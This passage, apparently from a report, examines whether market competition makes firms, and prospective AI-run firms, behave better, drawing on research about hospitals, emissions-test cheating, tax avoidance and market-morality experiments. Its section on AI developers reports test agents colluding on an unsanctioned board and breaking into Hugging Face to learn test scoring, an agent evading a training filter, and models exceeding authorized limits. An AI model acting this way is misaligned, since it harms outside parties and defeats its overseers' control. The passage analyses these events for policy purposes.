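| Information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, then published infection and death rates |
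| Waiting times under competition | Shorter | No clear change |
| Heart-attack deaths under competition | Higher | Lower |

Suppose a hospital does 1,000 planned operations a year at a fixed price of £5,000 each. Each operation costs £4,000, so the hospital has £1 million left over. Better nursing would add £200 to the cost of each operation and cut the surplus on each to £800. The hospital would then need 250 more patients a year to keep its £1 million surplus, and any more than that would increase it. A manager who believes that patients and their doctors will notice the better nursing has a reason to pay for it.

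The incentive is reversed if hospitals and health authorities negotiate prices and the authorities can't judge the nursing. A hospital that cuts £200 of nursing from each operation can lower its price to £4,800, keep the same £1,000 surplus and win the contract. Its rivals then have to cut their own nursing or lose patients. The managers could be equally decent under both systems, but under the 1990s rules the easiest thing to cut was quality that the buyer couldn't see.

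Cooper and colleagues add that family doctors were useful judges of quality. A patient may have a hip replaced only once, but the doctor sees many patients come back from the same hospitals and can use that experience to advise the next one. Very few markets have an adviser like this for every customer.

A fixed price does not guarantee good results either. If the government in the example had set the price at £4,100, a hospital that provided better nursing would have lost £100 on every patient, however many came. Low prices may explain why a Californian study found that competition at fixed prices was associated with more deaths. The researchers argued that the government had paid hospitals too little for treating older heart-attack patients. Some economists also doubt that the 1990s market gave English hospitals strong financial incentives, which makes the size of its effect harder to interpret.

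Evidence from elsewhere is mixed but mostly favourable. Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, reviewed 14 studies published since 2015. Eight found that quality rose with competition, at least in the short term. One found the opposite, two had mixed results and three found no link. The good results include fewer stroke deaths in competitive parts of Germany after hospitals' performance became public in 2008. In England, however, the quality of hip and knee replacements fell as competition rose, even though patients choose where to have those operations.

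Research on American hospitals is less encouraging. An earlier review that Timofeyev and colleagues summarize covered 143 possible links between competition and hospitals' strategies and results. Of these, 35 were positive, 38 were negative and 70 were not statistically significant. But this count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, and *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality*, a 2022 commentary, argues that most of the well-designed studies favour competition.

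### Do bad firms improve or disappear?

The number of general hospitals in England fell only from 180 to 175 between 2003 and 2007, because of government reorganization. The gains therefore came from hospitals that stayed open and changed. Alchian's account of market selection relies more on bad firms closing and better ones replacing them.

A higher average score doesn't show whether competition has improved firms or only closed the worst ones. Suppose the bread at five bakeries scores 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 out of 12, an average of 6. If competition closes the worst bakery, the average rises to 7. If every baker improves by one point instead, the average also rises to 7. Closures narrow the spread of scores by removing the lowest, whereas equal improvement raises every score and leaves the spread unchanged.

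In *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2020) used this difference to study American plants that make ready-mix concrete. Wet concrete hardens quickly, so plants compete only with others nearby, which let him compare many separate local markets. He also examined whether customers in competitive markets moved more of their business to productive plants, and modelled plants' decisions to close. In all three tests, he found no evidence that competitive markets weeded out more of the unproductive plants. Plants in those markets were more productive because they responded to competition directly, perhaps by specializing or improving their management.

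The census recorded more than 5,000 concrete plants in each year Backus studied, but he could not use about a third of them because they were too small to fill in the full survey. If small plants close more often than large ones, as seems likely, the study may understate how much competition drives out weak plants.

When firms do close, the least efficient do not always close first. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate records of each producer's prices and quantities, whereas most earlier studies had only revenue, which combines the two. Suppose one bakery makes 1,200 loaves and sells them at $3.50, while another makes 1,000 from the same amount of flour and labour and sells them at $4.20. Both take in $4,200 and look equally productive in the accounts, although the first is 20% more efficient. The second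 may have a better location or more loyal customers.

Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and demand each affect a firm's survival, so markets select for profitability, which depends only partly on efficiency. They also found that new producers charge less than established ones. Revenue-based measures therefore understate newcomers' efficiency, and might do the same for an AI-run firm that enters a market with low prices.

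These findings weaken the claim that the market would *select* good AI-run firms. If the concrete industry is a fair guide, much of the benefit of competition comes from firms that change what they do under pressure. Someone has to notice that customers are leaving, work out why and act. Losing customers did not correct the AI manager at Andon Café, and Claudius improved largely because people at Anthropic made changes. For now, AI-run firms may respond to competition mainly through the humans who own and supervise them. That would make an attentive owner more important. Dryden and colleagues similarly found that a dominant shareholder could substitute for competition.

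Better AI managers might respond without help. Selection might also work faster on them than on concrete plants, because an owner can copy software but not a good plant manager, though it would still be selection for profit.

### Human managers in every sample

Every firm in these studies had human managers and staff, was subject to laws that courts enforced, and could be investigated by journalists. The strongest studies use difference-in-differences, which removes the effects of whatever all the hospitals have in common, including medical training, professional duty, inspectors and newspapers. These studies estimate what more competition adds when those things are present, so they can't show what it would do without them.

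Staff pride may have been essential to the improvement in English hospitals. The American Economic Association suggests that the hospitals improved partly because doctors and nurses took pride in being the best, and staff told a government panel that they wanted their hospitals to be known for particular procedures. If pride helped turn the pressure to attract patients into better care, an AI manager under the same pressure might look for a cheaper way to attract them than improving care.

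The 1990s reform is a reason not to rely too heavily on this. English hospitals then had the same kind of doctors and nurses, with the same professional ethics, yet more patients died where competition was stronger. Human staff did not make up for badly designed rules. A government could also set prices and publish death rates for AI-run hospitals, and the contrast between the two reforms suggests that these rules would matter a great deal.

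The wage evidence is limited in a different way, because Becker's argument depends on some employers being less prejudiced than others. Those employers can profit by hiring the workers whom the others underpay. If most firms in a city used the same AI system to hire people and set wages, they might all undervalue the same workers, and there might be no rival that noticed those workers were underpaid.

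A direct test would compare AI-run firms with human-run firms facing the same rivals and rules. The few AI-run shops of 2025 and 2026 don't come close to allowing that comparison.

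## When does competition reward cutting ethical and safety corners?

Competition between English hospitals in the 1990s seems to have rewarded cuts to care that the health authorities paying for it could not judge. The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that competition can reward unethical conduct in a similar way, and that people often blame greed for practices that competition has spread, such as child labour, bribery and misleading company accounts.

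### When rivals cut their costs

Suppose two factories, North and South, make identical shoes and sell 1,000 pairs a month between them. Buyers care mostly about price. A pair costs $10 to make with adult workers and $8 with child workers.

If both factories hire only adults, each charges $12 and sells 500 pairs. If only one hires children, it charges $11 and sells 800 pairs, while the other sells 200 pairs at $12. If both hire children, they undercut each other until the price reaches $9.50, and each sells 500 pairs again. Their monthly profits are:

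| | South hires only adults | South hires children |
|---|---|---|
| **North hires only adults** | North $1,000, South $1,000 | North $400, South $2,400 |
| **North hires children** | North $2,400, South $400 | North $750, South $750 |

The North and South factories each earn more by hiring children, whatever the other does. So both hire them, and each earns $750, less than if neither had. Shoe buyers gain because they pay $2.50 less a pair. If each factory also owes $500 a month on a loan and only South hires children, North loses $100 a month and eventually closes.

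Shleifer argues that competition can weaken a factory's ethics without forcing it to close. He treats ethical conduct as something that owners pay for, and assumes that they buy less of it when their income falls. Once South hires children, refusing to do the same costs North $350 a month. An owner who could earn only $750 may decide that this is too much, while the owner of a famous brand who earns $10,000 could easily afford it. Shleifer therefore thought that protests might stop Nike from using child labour, because its name lets it charge more than an unknown rival, but would do little to change an unknown subcontractor's conduct.

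Becker argued that competition gradually reduces discrimination because prejudice costs employers money. Child labor saves them money, so competition spreads it.

Shleifer applied the same test to bribes. If a customs officer takes a bribe to let goods in for less than the full tariff, the importer saves money and can undercut honest rivals, and neither of them has a reason to tell the police. If the officer demands a bribe on top of the full tariff, the importer's costs rise and he has good reason to complain.

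Investors may eventually punish a firm that inflates its profits, but Shleifer doubted that honest firms could always last until then. In the technology boom of the late 1990s, companies with high share prices could raise money cheaply and buy up others. A company that reported its profits honestly might have been taken over before anyone found out that its rivals had inflated theirs.

He did not assume that every condemned practice does harm overall. For some poor families, the alternative to child labour is malnutrition. He also expected competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and people with more money are willing to pay more for ethical conduct. But the essay is a short piece of theory with examples, and he did not estimate how long that would take.

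### When competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) proved in *The morality of markets* that, under certain conditions, firms behave just as ethically when competition is fierce as when it is weak.

A garage that tests cars for pollution can illustrate the proof. Suppose drivers of dirty cars would each pay $20 extra for a false pass, and the garage's owner dislikes giving one as much as she would dislike losing $30. She can refuse and still keep the driver by charging $20 less for an honest test. She would rather lose $20 than give a false pass, so she refuses. If ten more garages open nearby, she has to lower her prices, but refusing still costs her $20, so she still refuses.

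An earlier draft, *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022), states the general rule. Each firm chooses an ethical standard *a* at which

α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)

The left side is the benefit to society, per unit sold, of a slightly higher standard, multiplied by how much the owner cares about that benefit (α). The right side is the extra production cost plus the discount needed to keep buyers who dislike the higher standard. If buyers like it, the discount becomes a premium. The equation does not include the number of rivals.

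The result assumes that owners care about consequences in proportion to how much they sell, and that the cost of behaving better also rises in proportion to sales. Most importantly, it assumes that prices can change freely, because the garage owner keeps her customers by offering a discount.

If the state fixes the price of a test, she can't do that. Suppose each driver is worth $50 to her in profit, mostly from later repairs. If one in five of the drivers she refuses goes elsewhere, each refusal costs her $10 on average, and she stays honest. If more garages open and four in five go elsewhere, each refusal costs her $40, and she gives the false pass. Fixed prices have the opposite effect when buyers want the better conduct, because behaving well is then the main way to attract them. This fits the English hospital reform of 2006, which fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital.

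Competition can also erode ethics when some firms are more scrupulous than others. Suppose a vehicle test costs a garage $15 to carry out, drivers will pay $20 more for a false pass than for an honest test, and garages selling false passes have competed the price down to $15. To match them, an honest garage would have to do the test for free and give the driver $5, which it couldn't do for long. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, very strong competition pulls every firm towards the standard of the least ethical profit-seeking one, and a single profit-seeker entering a market of charities is enough to cause this.

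A firm run by an AI that follows an instruction to make money and gives no weight to anything else would be of that kind. But customers, investors and workers still matter in the model, since workers may accept lower pay at a decent firm, which offsets some of the cost of behaving decently. An AI-run firm with hardly any workers would save little this way.

Critics question how often the reassuring conditions hold. Baland (2026) points out that the result relies on buyers seeing perfectly how each firm behaves. Dewatripont and Tirole had considered buyers who learn the truth only if a scandal breaks. They found that firms then choose a lower standard, because good conduct wins them fewer customers, but that the strength of competition still makes no difference. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) argues that competition also drives out highly ethical firms. Dewatripont and Tirole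 largely concede this for firms that can't cover their costs, so much of the disagreement is about how common such firms are.

### Car tests, credit ratings and taxes

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted the other garages within 0.2 miles of each one. Garages had a reason to please drivers, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

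Each extra garage nearby raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed because of each extra rival. The first rival had a larger effect than later ones.

Areas with many garages might have had cleaner cars or busier mechanics, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, could not lose customers, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby.

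The researchers also compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but this resets indicators that show whether the car has run its own checks. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars built before 2001 but only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Nearby rivals raised pass rates for older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. This is strong evidence of cheating, although the researchers inferred it from test results and did not observe it directly.

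New garages responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers and could not use low opening prices to attract more. Defenders of markets usually expect newcomers to discipline bad firms, but here the newcomers were more willing to bend the rules.

The evidence on credit ratings is less settled. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company issuing a bond usually pays for its own rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to compete. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies then gave higher ratings, and that their ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately.

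However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect and found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries. For example, if Fitch grew fastest in industries whose companies deserved high ratings, competition would appear to have inflated those ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* (Alsakka) even found that competition weakened agencies' tendency to inflate governments' ratings. The original finding is therefore weaker evidence than the car tests.

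Tax avoidance is closer to Shleifer's example, because a firm that pays less tax can charge lower prices. *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Cai and Liu, 2009) compared the profits that Chinese industrial firms reported with the profits implied by national accounting methods. Firms in more competitive markets avoided more tax. A related study, *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?* (Cai, Liu and Xiao), covered more than 20,000 large and medium-sized firms between 1995 and 2002. Firms at a disadvantage to their competitors also hid a larger share of their profits, which is consistent with Shleifer's argument about falling incomes.

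Pittman and Podolski (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Tax Avoidance*, found a similar pattern with imports. A one-standard-deviation rise in import competition reduced firms' effective tax rates by 9%, and the link was among the strongest in firms short of money. But tax avoidance may not keep rising with competition. In Li, Qiu and colleagues' model (2021, *Two Faces of Product Market Competition and Tax Avoidance*), competition first increases tax avoidance, because managers fear punishment for poor results, and later reduces it, because shareholders gain less from each tax saving.

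### Studies that found the opposite

Other researchers have found that competition makes firms behave better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* summarizes a study by Jie Chen, Xuan Tian and two co-authors, who found that firms whose products were under more threat from rivals committed less misconduct. Misconduct also fell in industries where large tariff cuts had suddenly let in foreign competitors. The firms' own behaviour probably did not cause the tariff cuts, so this is a useful test of whether competition reduces misconduct.

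Competition mattered most where managers had more reason to neglect their duties. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but only if they faced competitive pressure. Firms under that pressure also spent more on safety and had fewer injuries.

Caroline Flammer's research on American tariff cuts likewise found that manufacturers' social responsibility scores rose when foreign competition increased. Daniel Fernández-Kranz and Juan Santaló found that firms in more competitive industries had better social ratings. Such ratings depend largely on conduct that outsiders can see, which a firm can use to attract customers. They probably capture less of what a firm hides.

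The results are easier to reconcile by asking who bears the harm and what the paying customer knows about it.

| Case | Who bears the harm | What the paying customer sees | Conduct when competition rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York car tests | People who breathe the fumes | The false pass, and wants it | Worse |
| Company bond ratings | Investors who trust the rating | The high rating, and wants it | Disputed |
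| Chinese firms' taxes | The public | Almost nothing | Worse |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Waiting times, death rates, a doctor's advice | Better |
| Corporate misconduct in general | Varies | Whatever becomes public | Better |

Giving customers more information discourages corner-cutting only if they would object to what they learn. A driver who asks a garage for a false pass already knows it is false, and publishing each garage's pass rate might even help drivers find the most lenient one. Patients, by contrast, would have reason to avoid a hospital if they could see that it had cut its nursing. The case for relying on markets is therefore strongest when the harm falls on buyers and they can detect it. Preventing harm to other people depends on buyers' consciences or on enforced rules.

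An AI manager could strengthen these patterns. If it adjusted each part of the business based on how that part affects sales, it would learn to protect whatever customers notice and spend less on the rest. A cynical human manager could do the same, but more slowly.

### AI developers under competition

Companies that build advanced AI systems face a problem similar to the shoe factories'. Customers want the most capable system, but some of the harm could fall on people who never bought it, for example if it helps someone break into a hospital's computers. Testing and safeguards take time, and rivals can use that time to release something better.

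Two leading developers have taken their rivals' behaviour into account in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

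Both changes follow the same reasoning as North's once South has started hiring children. A developer that stops while others continue falls behind them and may prevent little harm.

That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported its findings in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

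OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around an internet filter during training, the company paused work on its most capable models more broadly. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after disclosing that its models had breached three organizations during tests.

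Optimists can fairly point out that these companies gave up time and probably money, although no law required them to stop. The harm was public and had an identifiable victim, much like the misconduct that Chen and Tian's study found competition to punish. But Hugging Face was unusually well placed to detect and publicize an attack. The first pause was also short. On 3 September, six days after its largest run resumed, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

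The companies' proposals support a less optimistic reading. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to on its own. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days earlier, Reuters reported. In the shoe example, a binding rule against child labour would raise both factories' profits from $750 to $1,000, so even a purely selfish owner might want one.

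Selfish owners might also want rules that limit competition. The guilds Smith described defended their restrictions as protection for customers, and an agreement among leading developers to slow down could protect them from newcomers. A rule can benefit the firms that ask for it and still prevent harm, so their self-interest alone isn't a reason to reject it. But it is a good reason for someone other than the developers to write the rules.

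So far, governments have not imposed joint limits. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had already suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the report that OpenAI had shelved its own release.

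### Can competition raise safety standards?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can produce a "race to the top". If one developer adopts a demanding safety practice and still does well, its rivals come under pressure from customers, employees and the public to match it. In September, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

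Dewatripont and Tirole's model gives this reply some support. When prices can't adjust, one firm's good conduct often makes good conduct easier for its rivals. Suppose a town has two garages, the state fixes the price, and every driver goes to whichever garage gives false passes. Each driver is still worth $50 to a garage, and each owner still minds giving a false pass as much as losing $30. If both garages are honest, they split the drivers evenly. A garage that started cheating would win the other's half, which is worth $25 per driver in town. But its owner would then have to give every driver a false pass, which she minds as much as losing $30 per driver, so she prefers to stay honest.

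The same town can also get stuck with two dishonest garages, because an owner who turns honest alone loses all her drivers to the other garage, which still gives false passes. In the model, both garages cheating is always a stable outcome, while both staying honest is stable only if the owners care enough.

The comparison is loose because AI developers can change their prices. But a developer that has paused can discount only its older models, which may not satisfy customers who want the newest capabilities. Pressure to match rivals has also pushed developers toward both stronger and weaker safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 clause, for example, allows it to respond to a competitor's weaker safeguards.

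Customers are most likely to reward safety that protects them. A bank that gives AI agents access to its accounts has good reason to choose a developer whose agents stay within their limits. It has much less reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop other customers from using the same model to attack strangers. Outside evaluators would make both kinds of safety easier to see, and accepting them would delay a developer only slightly. A long pause would delay it far more, and Amodei's essay leaves the pace of development to agreement among rivals and governments.

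## Does trading in markets make people behave better?

Shleifer, like Dewatripont and Tirole, took business owners' consciences as given and asked how far competition lets owners act on them. Many eighteenth-century writers made the bolder claim that trade improves people's characters. They expected those who bought and sold for a living to become more honest, more punctual and less violent. Scholars call this the *doux commerce* thesis, from the French for "gentle commerce". If it is right, ordinary firms behave well partly because trading has improved the people who work in them.

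### Gentle commerce

Hirschman's *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982) traces the history of the idea that trading in markets makes people behave better. It begins with the French philosopher Montesquieu, who held in the 1740s that it was "almost a general rule" that commerce and gentle manners go together. Thomas Paine wrote in *The Rights of Man* (1792) that commerce had brought the world closer to universal civilization than anything else that did not come directly from moral principles. David Hume and Adam Smith credited trade and manufacturing with making people hard-working, frugal, punctual and honest.

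Hirschman found that these writers rarely explained how trade did this. The most detailed account he found was in a technical book on commerce by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. According to Ricard, a merchant learns to be prudent in what he says and does, and avoids vice, or at least appears to, because a scandal would make it harder for him to borrow. Hirschman remarks that the improvement may include a little hypocrisy.

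The thesis combines several mechanisms, which could work separately.

In his lectures on jurisprudence in the 1760s, Adam Smith said that the Dutch, the most commercial people in Europe, were also the most faithful to their word. He attributed this to how often they traded, not to national character. A dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day, he argued, loses more from looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating. He thought ambassadors were less honest because two countries might make a treaty only two or three times in a century.

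Suppose a miller earns $10 on each honest delivery to a bakery and could make an extra $50 once by selling a short-weight sack. If the baker won't buy from him again either way, he makes more money by cheating. If she buys every week and would leave after being cheated, he would gain $50 once but lose $520 a year. The prospect of repeat business can therefore make him behave better without making him a more honest person.

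**Seeing the other side's view.** To sell anything, a trader has to work out what someone else wants. Hume thought that people grew more humane from the habit of talking together and contributing to each other's pleasure. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman quotes at length, thought competition forces a seller to study customers so closely that he may guess their wishes before they know them, which Simmel said "usually only love can do". But a swindler also studies his victims closely, so understanding customers does not guarantee goodwill towards them.

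**Mutual dependence.** Paine argued that commerce makes people and nations useful to each other, which gives them a reason to keep the peace. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim doubted that self-interest alone could hold people together, because interests change and any harmony between them hides a future conflict. He thought trade worked less directly, because people who cooperate for their own reasons acquire duties that they never meant to take on and that continue after the sale.

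### Corrosive, or too weak to matter

The optimism faded in the nineteenth century. Hirschman argues that European commerce had often been violent, but mostly towards people in Africa, Asia and America, until the Industrial Revolution brought upheaval to Europe itself. Merchants could therefore be gentle with each other while their trade ruined people who had no part in it, much as a New York garage can be courteous to drivers while letting their cars pollute the air.

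Critics then argued nearly the reverse of Montesquieu's case. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch wrote that markets depend on truthfulness, trust and restraint inherited from older societies and from religion. By encouraging people to pursue their own advantage, markets wear these away and eventually become harder to run. The case of the two shoe factories, and others like it, made this more persuasive, because purely selfish choices left both owners worse off. Hirschman explains that if real economies had avoided disaster, it was tempting to conclude that people had been quietly following older norms. But the same facts are consistent with markets producing new norms as the old ones fade.

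Other writers complained that markets were too weak. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued during the First World War that capitalism by itself would favour peace, and that war came from an older, aristocratic taste for heroics that capitalism had not displaced. Hirschman points out that this complaint assumes the gentle-commerce thesis, since it implies that trade would have civilized people if there had been more of it.

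Hirschman thought it overwhelmingly likely that trade both builds and erodes morals, and compared this to a firm having income and expenses at the same time. He did not try to measure either effect. He wrote that a crisis was possible if the losses exceeded the gains, but that anyone predicting one should specify the circumstances that would cause it.

He also noticed an awkward problem for economists who defend markets. Their strongest proofs concern perfect competition, in which many anonymous, fully informed buyers and sellers accept the going price. Nobody in such a market bargains, complains or gets to know anyone, so the ties that were supposed to improve people cannot form. A town where shoppers switch bakeries every morning to save two cents is close to the economists' ideal, but its bakers have little chance to form lasting relationships with customers. Such ties become less reliable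 as it gets easier for customers to leave.

The economist Deirdre McCloskey, the best-known modern defender of the thesis, argues in *The Bourgeois Virtues* (2006) that markets don't run on self-interest alone, and that commercial life draws on and cultivates courage, justice, temperance, love, faith and hope as well as prudence. With Arjo Klamer, she had earlier estimated that about a quarter of American national income came from persuasion, which includes much of the work of managers, teachers and salespeople. Persuading someone usually involves earning some trust. Her picture of merchants is richer than Smith's calculation about contracts, but examples of virtuous merchants don't show that trade made them virtuous. In the eighteenth century, Edmund Burke suggested the reverse, that people had to be civilized before they could trade much.

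### Villages, folklore and cows

Researchers have tried to answer this by comparing people who trade more with people who trade less. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran games in 15 mostly small-scale societies of foragers, herders, farmers and wage workers. In the simplest game, a person received about a day's local wage and decided how much to give to an anonymous member of the same community. The researchers measured each community's reliance on markets by the share of food that households bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People in communities that bought more of their food made more equal offers. People who belonged to a world religion also gave more.

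Markets may mainly teach people a rule for dealing fairly with strangers over money, so these results don't necessarily mean that people who trade are kinder. Foragers share in other ways. The Hadza of Tanzania, for example, were among the least generous in the game but share meat widely. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) describes the cross-cultural evidence as correlational, so that evidence doesn't rule out Burke's explanation.

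Later studies tried to make fairer comparisons. Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco (2023) studied 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some residents take part in the market economy and others live mostly outside it. Comparing people within the same village removes differences in climate, law and local history. In games where people could earn more by breaking the rules, those who took part in markets were more honest towards anonymous strangers than those who did not. People outside the market economy were more honest when their choices affected a fellow villager than when they affected a stranger. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for income, upbringing and family structure, although people who were more open to strangers may still have been more likely to seek paid work.

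In a study of 52 Ethiopian villages, Devesh Rustagi (2024) found stronger civic values closer to markets. He links this to the livestock trade, in which a seller may know that a cow is sick when the buyer doesn't, and the courts are little help afterwards. People who regularly face that risk have good reason to develop rules against cheating. Montesquieu thought trade improved conduct by making people gentler, but here the danger of being cheated seems to have improved it.

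Benjamin Enke (2022) studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Groups that used money and traded with other communities told more stories about trust, helping others and treating everyone by the same moral rules. Trading peoples might have had different morals before they began trading, so he also compared neighbouring groups and estimated exposure to trade from distance to old trade routes, a measure less likely to reflect their morals. He called the evidence for a causal effect tentative. Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz (2025) found a similar pattern in the United States between 1850 and 1920, where growing market integration shifted cooperation from relatives towards strangers.

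The field evidence is fairly consistent, but it supports a narrower claim than Paine's. People more exposed to markets tend to treat strangers more like members of their own group. Whether that counts as better behaviour depends partly on how much people owe their relatives and neighbours. The studies also provide little evidence about harm to people outside a trade, which was the problem with the car tests.

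### Ten euros or a mouse

In the most famous laboratory experiment on that kind of harm, *Morals and Markets*, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) asked people in Bonn whether they would let a laboratory mouse die in return for money. Participants saw a video of mice being gassed, and their choices decided whether real mice lived. The mice were surplus stock that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the researchers bought and looked after those that participants saved.

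Some participants chose between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life, and 46% took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. The figure was 76% in a larger market, which Legal Planet (2013) describes as having seven buyers and nine sellers. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn announcement, they suggested that traders share the guilt and tell themselves that if they refuse, "someone else will".

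Breyer and Weimann (2014) sharply criticized this conclusion in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, arguing that Falk and Szech had labeled their market and non-market conditions the wrong way round. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate decides alone at a fixed price, like the participants who were offered €10. Haggling in pairs over a known sum is much less typical of markets. On this reading, moral values were stronger in the more market-like condition.

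They also compared how many mice died. The share was 45.9% when people chose alone and 47.7% when pairs bargained, so it hardly differed. Falk and Szech replied that the second figure should have been far lower. If 45.9% of people would accept €10 or less, the chance of two such people meeting is 0.459 × 0.459, or about 21%. But Breyer and Weimann noted that a deal needs only two people whose minimum prices add up to €20 or less. Someone who would accept €4 can reach a deal with someone who wants €15, so the 21% is too low, although the criticism does not establish the right figure.

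The most damaging objection was that the market condition differed from the individual condition in several ways at once. Participants in the market bargained ten times, with only one randomly chosen round counting, while those who chose alone did so once. Bartling and colleagues therefore tested the effect of repetition separately from the effect of the market. In their experiment, 404 people in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the researchers donate 60 francs, enough for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some bargained in pairs and others decided alone, either once or ten times. The table gives the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

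| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing a single decision made alone (top left) with ten rounds of market trading (bottom right) closely reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But the market made practically no difference with one round, and the gap with ten rounds was small enough to be chance. Repetition accounted for nearly all of the effect.

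Part of that difference comes from how the table counts people. Following Falk and Szech, it classifies them by the lowest price they accepted in any round. Someone whose minimum price varies between 8 and 14 francs will often not reveal the 8 if asked once, but probably will if asked ten times. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price over the ten rounds instead, the shares fell to about 57% in both the market and the individual version. That is still well above 41%, so repetition itself seems to have had some effect. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who had made a generous choice in one round may have felt entitled to a selfish one in another.

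This result need not contradict Smith's view that repeated dealing makes people honest, because participants in the repeated market had no reputation to protect. They met a randomly chosen partner each round, and the leprosy patient had no way to stop dealing with them. Repetition gave them more chances to take the money.

Bartling and colleagues do not rule out that markets can weaken morals, and Bartling's earlier experiments found less socially responsible behaviour in markets than in individual decisions. An hour-long laboratory experiment also can't show whether years of trading would change someone's character for better or worse.

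### Forty-five ways to ask the question

Because so much depends on the details of a single design, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tested many designs at once. Forty-five independent teams each devised an online experiment with a competitive version and a non-competitive one. The project randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments, about 400 to each. Each team had to register its plan in advance, and the project reported every result, so teams could not drop experiments that failed.

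The designs varied widely. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and dishonesty was measured by how much they exaggerated. In the competitive version, they earned a 70 pence bonus for reporting a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. In another design, people positioned sliders on a screen, then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In the competitive version, the best of 25 at the slider task won £10.

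Competition made behaviour worse on average, but only slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. That is less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If moral behaviour followed a bell curve, the average person in the competitive version would rank about 47th from the bottom among 100 people in the other version. Four of the designs found a clear negative effect, one found a clear positive effect, and most found neither. Among the half of the designs that other teams had rated highest for quality, there was no reliable effect.

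Results varied across designs by more than chance would produce. Huber and colleagues calculated that a design picked at random from this set could plausibly give a result anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31. A single experiment, including the one with the mice, is therefore poor evidence about markets in general. The online setting also limits the project's own conclusions, because participants competed with strangers and had no continuing relationship to protect. The project tested rivalry more than trade, so it is more relevant to whether competition corrupts people than to whether commerce improves them.

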